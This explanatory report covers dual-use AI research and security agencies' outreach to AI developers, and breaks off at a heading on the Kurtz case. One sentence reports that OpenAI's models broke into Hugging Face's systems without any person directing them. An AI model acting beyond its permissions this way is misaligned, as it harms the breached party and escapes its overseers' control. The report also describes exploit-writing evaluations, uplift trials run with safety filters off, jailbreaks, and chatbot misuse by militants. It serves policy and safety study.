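# Dual-use AI research and security agencies' outreach to AI developers

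## What dual use means and which agencies approach AI developers

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use when its results, whether a method, a program or a trained model, can be used for harm as well as good. A model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone who wants to spread the disease. Rival states also have reason to steal the most capable systems. For both reasons, police forces, intelligence services and cyber-defence agencies now seek out the companies and universities that build AI. The agencies warn developers about spies, ask to test models before release, sometimes offer help with vetting staff, and want to hear quickly when something goes wrong.

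Much of this contact is voluntary, and most of it is new. Security officials have long dealt with makers of weapons and aircraft, whose main customers are often governments, but the leading AI developers sell mostly to the public and to other businesses. The United States, home to most of these developers, changed how it deals with them twice in 2026, with two presidential directives in June and a task force under the head of the intelligence community in October. The United Kingdom and Canada divide the work differently.

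### Two meanings of dual use

In export law, an item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. European Union rules define the term in roughly this way and include software and technology, while American rules apply it to commercial goods with military or weapons-proliferation uses. A typical example is a machine tool that can cut either turbine blades or missile parts. Officials control such goods by listing them with technical thresholds and by asking who the buyer is. Export law mostly does not cover harmful uses that are not military, such as fraud.

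Biologists widened the term to cover work that can be used for benefit or harm, whether the harm is done by an army, a terrorist, a criminal or a lone individual. AI policy has drawn on this usage. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" roughly as a large and broadly applicable model that performs very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the term remained in use. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that in October 2026 the White House asked its science advisers to study AI risk under three headings, one of them "biosecurity and dual-use applications". Cybersecurity had a separate heading, which is odd because it provides the clearest example of dual use in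 AI.

A tool that finds flaws in software is an example of dual use. A program may, for instance, copy whatever a user types into a fixed space in memory without checking the length. A long entry then spills into the memory next to it, and a carefully chosen one can sometimes make the machine run the user's own commands. A flaw-finding tool reads the code, points to the faulty line and may produce an input that triggers the error, to prove that it is real. The software's maintainer needs that report to write a repair, but an attacker can use it to break into computers whose owners have not yet installed the repair.

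Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought this problem to Washington's attention in 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the model was so good at finding flaws in existing code that hostile users might turn it against sensitive computer systems. The company and the administration at first tried to restrict access. Experts soon recognised, Klare writes, that other firms, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities or would shortly.

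The export-law meaning of dual use is hard to apply to Mythos because it is a general-purpose model, not a specialised flaw-finding tool. The same model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that find a memory error can also draft a letter or summarise a contract. A ministry of defence and a secondary school can use identical copies, so there is no separate civilian version for officials to approve. A general-purpose model also has no dimension that an inspector can measure, like the precision of a lathe, so someone has to test what it can do, and its makers may not know beforehand. A foreign customer can also use it over the internet without any goods crossing a border.

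The benefit-and-harm meaning has the opposite problem of being too broad. It covers even chemistry textbooks and spreadsheets, since both can be used for good or bad ends. If every general-purpose model is dual-use in this sense, the label doesn't help officials decide which models deserve attention. It is more useful to ask how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, and whether defenders can use it faster than attackers. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 takes this narrower approach only for hacking, using a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

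### What counts as outreach

Outreach is contact that a security agency initiates with researchers or companies outside any investigation, to inform or advise them, ask for their help, or build a relationship. For example, an officer might visit a start-up to explain how foreign intelligence services recruit engineers. The start-up can decline the meeting without consequence.

That freedom to decline separates outreach from three other kinds of contact. In an investigation, officers look into a suspected offence or threat and can obtain warrants or subpoenas that compel an answer. The US Justice Department set up a task force for AI cases in the autumn of 2026, and *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, published in National Law Review, advised companies that use AI to prepare for scrutiny, possibly including subpoenas. Regulation binds everyone within its scope and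 carries penalties. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In procurement, the government is a buyer and can use its contracts as leverage. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which, Klare writes, essentially barred it from federal contracts. A federal judge later found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

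In practice these boundaries are less firm than the definitions. A company that hopes for a contract, or fears an export restriction, may not feel free to turn down a friendly visit. Officials also do not always sound like advisers. In October 2026 the leaders of the new federal task force told AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". The warning sounded like regulation, but members had discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan (2026) sets beside the warning in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

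### The American agencies and their new names

Readers who look up the American agencies will find unfamiliar titles because on 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes him as saying that morning, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal commentary, SI covers the same technology as the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. Older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump also gave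 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopts one, contracts and reporting duties that rest on the old definition could change in scope.

The new term is easy to misunderstand because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system, so far hypothetical or at least disputed, that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. In a federal document, the two-word term may refer to software as ordinary as a spam filter.

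The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has the strongest powers of the agencies that regularly contact developers. It leads federal investigations of computer break-ins and of foreign spying inside the United States, and its agents can make arrests and obtain search warrants through prosecutors and courts. It also belongs to the intelligence community, the group of agencies that collect and analyse secret information. Its field offices have staff whose job is to know local companies and universities.

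The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. It cannot arrest anyone or fine a company, but it can offer skill. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, credits the NSA with one of the government's deepest reserves of cyber talent. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The agency deals with industry largely through a unit that opened in 2023 as the AI Security Center and is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the unit's purpose as defending the nation's SI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia and other agencies. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also tasked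 the unit with building partnerships with "willing" companies.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for defending civilian government networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it mainly offers AI companies guidance and invitations. It also helps design the classified test of hacking ability. Its capacity is in doubt because, by Horizon's count, in June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director.

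The Commerce Department approaches developers through a small testing body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its page on the website of its parent agency, NIST, is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It works by agreement, and by May 2026 it had arrangements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is a civilian body, but its 2025 mandate from the Commerce Department includes developing evaluation methods with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence community.

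The Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories have resources that the other agencies lack, most importantly supercomputers and, at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, classified facilities staffed by experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Horizon reports that the laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, and considers them a plausible home for weapons-related testing if CAISI's role shrinks.

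### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put these scattered efforts under a new coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, who heads the intelligence community as Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, and Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

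The Force adopted its charter on 15 October for a 120-day term ending in mid-February 2027. It has no enforcement arm. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act on any wrongdoing, CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported. Michael is to design a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). It is unclear whether the system will stay voluntary, because the charter proposes to examine a legal duty to notify, according to press accounts in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

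For now the Force works by meeting with companies and persuading them. On 3 December its members met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose heads had all signed an AI safety accord at the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. This commitment is specific and has a deadline, but it is still only a promise made to officials in a meeting.

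### Britain and Canada

Britain's secret services advise companies through public-facing agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, advises companies on protecting their computer systems and helps after serious attacks. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, gives similar advice on physical security and on protecting against spies and insiders. Neither can order a private developer to do anything. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is responsible for testing models and depends on developers for access to unreleased ones.

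In Canada, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) both collects intelligence and approaches AI developers. It investigates threats to national security, with court warrants where it needs them, but has no power of arrest. For decades, the law made it much easier for CSIS to gather information from companies and universities than to share information with them. Parliament loosened that restriction in 2024, so CSIS can now share more of what it knows with organisations outside the federal government.

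### Five roles

An agency can have five roles in dealing with a developer. An adviser gives the developer information to encourage it to protect itself. An evaluator examines a model to learn what it can do, which requires access that competitors would pay a lot for. A customer buys or uses the model and wants it to work on the customer's terms. An investigator determines whether someone, possibly the developer, has broken the law. An intelligence collector gathers information for the government's own use, usually without telling anyone what happens to it. Most of the bodies described above have more than one of these roles.

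| Agency | Powers that matter to a developer | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| FBI (US) | Arrests; subpoenas and warrants through prosecutors and courts | Adviser, investigator, collector |
| NSA (US) | Foreign interception; designation of covered frontier models | Adviser, evaluator, customer, collector |
| CISA (US) | Binding directives to civilian federal agencies only | Adviser, evaluator (helps design the classified test) |
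| CAISSI (US) | None; tests by agreement | Adviser, evaluator |
| Energy Department laboratories (US) | None; own classified computers and weapons expertise | Evaluator, customer |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordination; recommendations to the president | Convener of agencies that between them hold all five |
| NCSC (UK) | None over private developers | Adviser; its parent, GCHQ, collects |
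| NPSA (UK) | None over private developers | Adviser; its parent, MI5, collects |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | None; tests by agreement | Adviser, evaluator |
| CSIS (Canada) | Security investigations under court warrant; no arrests | Adviser, collector |

The NSA is the hard case. According to Defense One (2026), the agency was already testing Mythos in May 2026 while Commerce officials resisted a White House proposal to place an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. The argument for giving the NSA a role in evaluation is that few people can judge a model's hacking ability better than professional hackers with security clearances. But those hackers break into foreign systems using software flaws of the kind that Mythos finds. An agency that learns of a flaw must either tell the software's maker or keep it for an operation. The US government has a formal procedure for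 that choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the NSA provides its secretariat. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should be responsible for evaluation.

Placing CAISSI in a civilian department does not remove the problem, however. CAISSI tests models for the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, so a company that hands over an unreleased model is dealing with a possible regulator. The Brennan Center notes that the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 prompted questions about whether the company's dispute with the Pentagon had played a part. The administration's allies denied that it had. Still, a developer that has had a dispute with one department now has to wonder about the motives of another.

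The overlap is older and simpler at the FBI. When a company reports a theft to a friendly agent, it is also reporting to an investigator, who may find in the same records that the company broke the law. The Justice Department's new task force, which includes the FBI, is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force.

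## How AI research becomes a security concern

Security agencies usually approach an AI developer about a specific concern rather than its research in general. Such a concern usually develops in four steps. First, a general ability of AI systems improves, such as writing code or answering questions about viruses. Second, someone notices a harmful use for it. Third, someone estimates the uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other means available to them. Finally, a body outside the laboratory, perhaps a ministry or an intelligence agency, takes up the matter.

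### Where the steps fail

A model's improvement can surprise its developer. Anthropic did not set out to make Claude Mythos a hacking tool. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the model's skill with software flaws to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that the company's best public model was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them.

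Recognizing a harmful use requires thinking like an attacker, which most researchers have no reason to do. Once someone has imagined a harm, it is tempting to skip estimating the risk. In 2019, OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It had not measured that risk, and it released the full model nine months later. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026), no major developer judged another system too dangerous for the public until Mythos.

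Estimates of a model's dangerous abilities often come too late. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting of specialists at which one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and had used models created in 2022. Academic trials usually have to test models that are already on sale, so the public already has access to any dangerous ability they find.

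The last step has no set procedure. Rebecca Hersman, a weapons-policy specialist, compares the government's handling of Anthropic's models in June 2026 to a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues that the next case will be harder. Companies and agencies have long shared information about cyberattacks, which are common, but they have no established channel for biological threats, where much of what the government knows is highly classified.

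### Misuse, theft and state demand

The four steps describe a worry that a model's users may misuse it, and some already have. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cites University of Cambridge research which found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several commercial chatbots, in part to design explosive devices.

Agencies also worry that a rival state will steal or copy a model. This concern hardly depends on uplift, because a model that would not help a terrorist can still be worth billions to a competitor. Anyone who steals the model weights can run the system without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Specialists who met in Washington in July 2025 thought that many laboratories still protected their weights about as well as a university or start-up would, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial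 Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other's outputs (distillation). In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA jointly accused companies based in China of doing this on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026).

Government agencies also want to use these models themselves, and some officials want to buy a model for the same abilities that make others want to restrict it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." The New York Times had found that the agency was using its trials of Mythos both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model spots weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

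These concerns require different responses from a developer. It limits misuse by vetting customers and training the model to refuse harmful requests. It guards against theft by keeping as few copies of the weights as it can and restricting which employees can access them. A military or intelligence customer may want a copy on its own network with fewer refusals, which weakens the safeguards against misuse and gives the company another copy to protect. An engineer who receives a call from an agency therefore needs to know which of these concerns prompted it, and it may be all of them.

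### A warning in 2018 and an experiment in 2021

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018, described how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the following five years. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a digital-rights group and OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper recommended that researchers look out for harmful uses, that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that the field borrow methods from disciplines with more experience of dual use, above all computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion.

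The remaining recommendation asked researchers and engineers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and to contact "relevant actors" when they can foresee a harmful application. Brundage and colleagues thus expected scientists to make the first contact. But the recommendation did not specify whom to contact, and it could help only those who had already thought of the harm.

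In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina run by Sean Ekins, to speak at a conference about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's scientists wrote afterwards, in an article that Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They decided to try such a misuse themselves. Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors, one of them from Spiez, published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

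The company already had a program that designs molecules. The program proposes a structure, other models predict its properties, and the resulting score steers the next proposals. Normally the score rises when a molecule is likely to act on a disease target and falls when it is likely to be toxic. For the experiment, the team reversed the treatment of toxicity, so that molecules predicted to be poisonous scored higher. In less than six hours on an ordinary company server, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that passed the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, and many of the others were new structures with a higher predicted toxicity than known agents.

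The famous figure of 40,000 counts predicted molecules, none of which the team made or tested. Models that predict toxicity are least reliable for structures unlike those they were trained on, and the most striking candidates were of that kind. The experiment did rediscover real weapons, which suggests that the scoring had some validity. But it did not address how an attacker would synthesize a candidate, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it or deliver it. It also had no comparison group, and the people who ran it were professionals using their own software, so it does not show what a novice could do. Soon afterwards, in *A different shade of grey* (2022), the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay made the related point that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can choose among known poisons gains little from a list of untested ones.

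The Urbina study reached only the second of the four steps, but agencies took it up anyway. The White House science office and the National Security Council got in touch the month it was published. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited Ekins to speak in August, and the FBI telephoned. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Filippa Lentzos, a co-author at King's College London, said she hoped the work could be a "springboard" for policy. The American agencies seem to have learned of the danger from a journal article, more than half a year after a Swiss laboratory asked the question that led to the study.

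### Measuring biological uplift

Since then, researchers have tried to supply the missing estimate for biology. They usually run a trial in which they randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI, then divide the success rate of the AI group by that of the other group. A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and 2 means that it doubled the success rate. In AI safety, "uplift" mostly refers to gains that could create a risk, but elsewhere it refers to any measurable improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a label for studies because it doesn't specify what they measured or how.

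Anthropic found no benefit from AI assistance in a 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures. It later gave participants up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Those using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer serious errors, according to the Brazilian news site Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic then activated stricter safeguards for Opus 4, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education obtain such weapons. Such estimates rarely come in time to affect how a company protects its model. However, the trial tested only planning, and someone with a plan would still have to obtain the weapon.

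Two larger studies published in February 2026 appear to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of biology on eight sets of difficult questions and computer exercises. Those who could consult AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert results. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

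The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. This suggests that the uplift from a given model isn't fixed and could grow as people learn to use it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The organisers taught them only safety and how to use a chatbot, and gave them goals without instructions. Half could also use the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

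Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, but with only nine successes the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Weaker evidence suggested some benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), about six days sooner, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that interval also includes no effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

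The chat transcripts from the trial suggest that bad advice from the models may explain the gap between 4.16 and roughly 1.4. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published on 6 November by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to order. Models released in 2026 get much more of this right. Many sceptics take comfort in another possible explanation, that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that no text conveys. But if bad advice held the novices back, the reassuring result applies to a generation of models that the industry has since replaced.

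A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had attacked the tacit-knowledge argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. SecureBio exists to warn about such risks, and more accurate advice does not prove that a novice will succeed in the laboratory. Only another trial there with current models would settle that. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still considers chatbots' effect on today's risk relatively limited and worries more about specialised models that learn from DNA, according to a Greek account by Enikos of a *New York Times* analysis.

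Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Up to two-thirds of the lab's resources could therefore come from companies whose models it will study. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helps design tests of virological skill, expects a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year, The Irish Times reported.

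### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead offered it to large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before other developers produced models as capable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and had been discussing the model with US officials. A source told Axios that OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026), so these organisations' head start was likely to be short.

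The decision depended on the difference between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to break in. AI could already find flaws. Opus 4.6, the previous model, had found about 500 that nobody knew of in open-source software. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete attack.

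Carlini and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos succeeded 181 times. In a test on roughly a thousand open-source projects, which ranked crashes by severity from one to five, Opus 4.6 got above level two once. Mythos reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten targets. It also found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, the oldest a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. This anecdote is the closest the announcement comes to measuring how much the model helps novices, though people who work at an AI company are not typical novices.

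Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped attackers, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims are hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each secret document. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the text existed in April and has not changed since.

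Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

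*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had soon completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and a second one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), though the institute could not yet tell whether this was a new pace or a single jump.

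### The doubters

Many security experts thought Mythos was good but doubted it was exceptional. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that a large share of cybersecurity professors found it roughly what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "a big deal" that was unlikely to end the world, and compared the undefended test networks to the world's worst goalkeeper. In June, more than 100 security specialists protesting against the export order on Anthropic's newer models wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good".

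The dispute between Anthropic and its critics is mainly about the baseline, as it is in biology. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that Anthropic had not compared its results with those of existing automated security tools or given a false alarm rate. The complaint about false alarms is only partly fair. Most of the published cases are errors in how a program handles memory, and a separate checking tool can confirm that those errors are real. Her complaint still holds for other kinds of flaw. The complaint about existing tools also holds, since Anthropic's headline comparisons were with its own earlier models.

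AISLE, a company that sells AI-based bug hunting, tried to provide a baseline. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave code from Anthropic's published examples to smaller and partly open models. All eight models recognised one fairly simple flaw, but only one fully recovered the subtle flaw in OpenBSD. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems) reviewed this and other objections and found the AISLE experiment weak, because the models had received the relevant code and strong hints about what to look for, and nobody had asked them to build an exploit. When another company, Semgrep, pointed older models at the right files without hints, none found either flaw. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who called Mythos hype and relied on AISLE's results, also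 advises AISLE.

On most hacking benchmarks, Mythos did no better than GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, but those benchmarks test general hacking or flaws that are already public. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a flaw in a browser component into an attack. On that benchmark, Mythos reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run and was probably the better choice for most everyday security work.

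Results from real software are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program cURL, had it scanned with Mythos. The scan found one minor flaw, and Stenberg called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Firefox's developers repaired 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and 271 of them were found with Mythos. The results may differ because cURL is small and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly.

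The most damaging objection concerns Anthropic's own exploit test. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that Mythos succeeded in 72% of attempts, but nearly always by exploiting the same two flaws. With those removed, its success rate fell to 4.4%. This appears to be the Firefox test with the 181 successes. If so, the ratio of 181 to two shows mainly that Mythos could reliably exploit two particular flaws. The 4.4% rate is much less striking, though still several times that of Opus 4.6.

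The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the April announcement. Mythos was probably well ahead of public models at building exploits, but not far ahead at much else. That was enough to justify giving defenders a few months' head start. It didn't show that Anthropic had a weapon nobody else could soon match, and Anthropic itself had predicted that such abilities would spread.

### What Senator Warner said about the NSA

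Two months after the announcement, on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate committee that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Many readers online concluded that an AI had hacked the NSA.

Government testers used Anthropic's Mythos model in an authorised exercise on their own networks; the model did not hack the NSA. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) adds that the exercise took place through Project Glasswing and that the NSA declined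 to comment. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that a journalist who had helped spread the quotation about Mythos wrote that it would be "a mistake to read that literally", since the result surely depended on other tools and particular conditions.

The public evidence is a senator's recollection of a general's private briefing and an anonymous correction saying that the test involved finding weaknesses, not breaking in. Even the stronger version doesn't establish uplift, because no official has disclosed how long the same testers would have needed without Mythos. Warner still used the anecdote to argue for faster testing of models before release, according to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, and it carried more weight with a committee than benchmark scores would have.

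### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June the cyber-defence agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. Their leaders wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories included the heads of the British and Canadian cyber centres, the NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting director of CISA.

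Despite the alarming tone, the agencies recommended ordinary precautions and acknowledged that none was new. They advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in to what, rehearse for a breach, and use AI in their own defence. The advice is for boards and executives in every industry, and the statement contains no specific requests to the companies that build the models. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan reports that Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney thought small and medium-sized businesses would be the most exposed, "like sitting ducks".

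The agencies gave no evidence for their timetable. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* noted that the statement did not cite classified sources, so readers had to decide how much weight to give the signatories' access to secrets. Eleven months earlier, the specialists at the Washington meeting on AI and cybersecurity had broadly agreed that attackers were making only incremental use of AI, because phishing and stolen passwords already worked well enough.

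Later events have supported the agencies' position. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing them to. By late summer, several developers had models comparable to the one Anthropic had withheld in April, and in October Anthropic opened its newest Mythos to security professionals who pass its checks. The advice about faster updates also looks sound, since software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found when Anthropic announced it.

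## What the FBI's outreach to biologists achieved

The FBI tried to befriend biologists before security agencies did the same with AI developers. From 2009 it spent about ten years getting to know them, including amateurs who worked in garages and rented rooms, and people on both sides recorded much of what happened. A year before the outreach began, a prosecution that had made many biologists afraid of the bureau collapsed.

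### The Kurtz case

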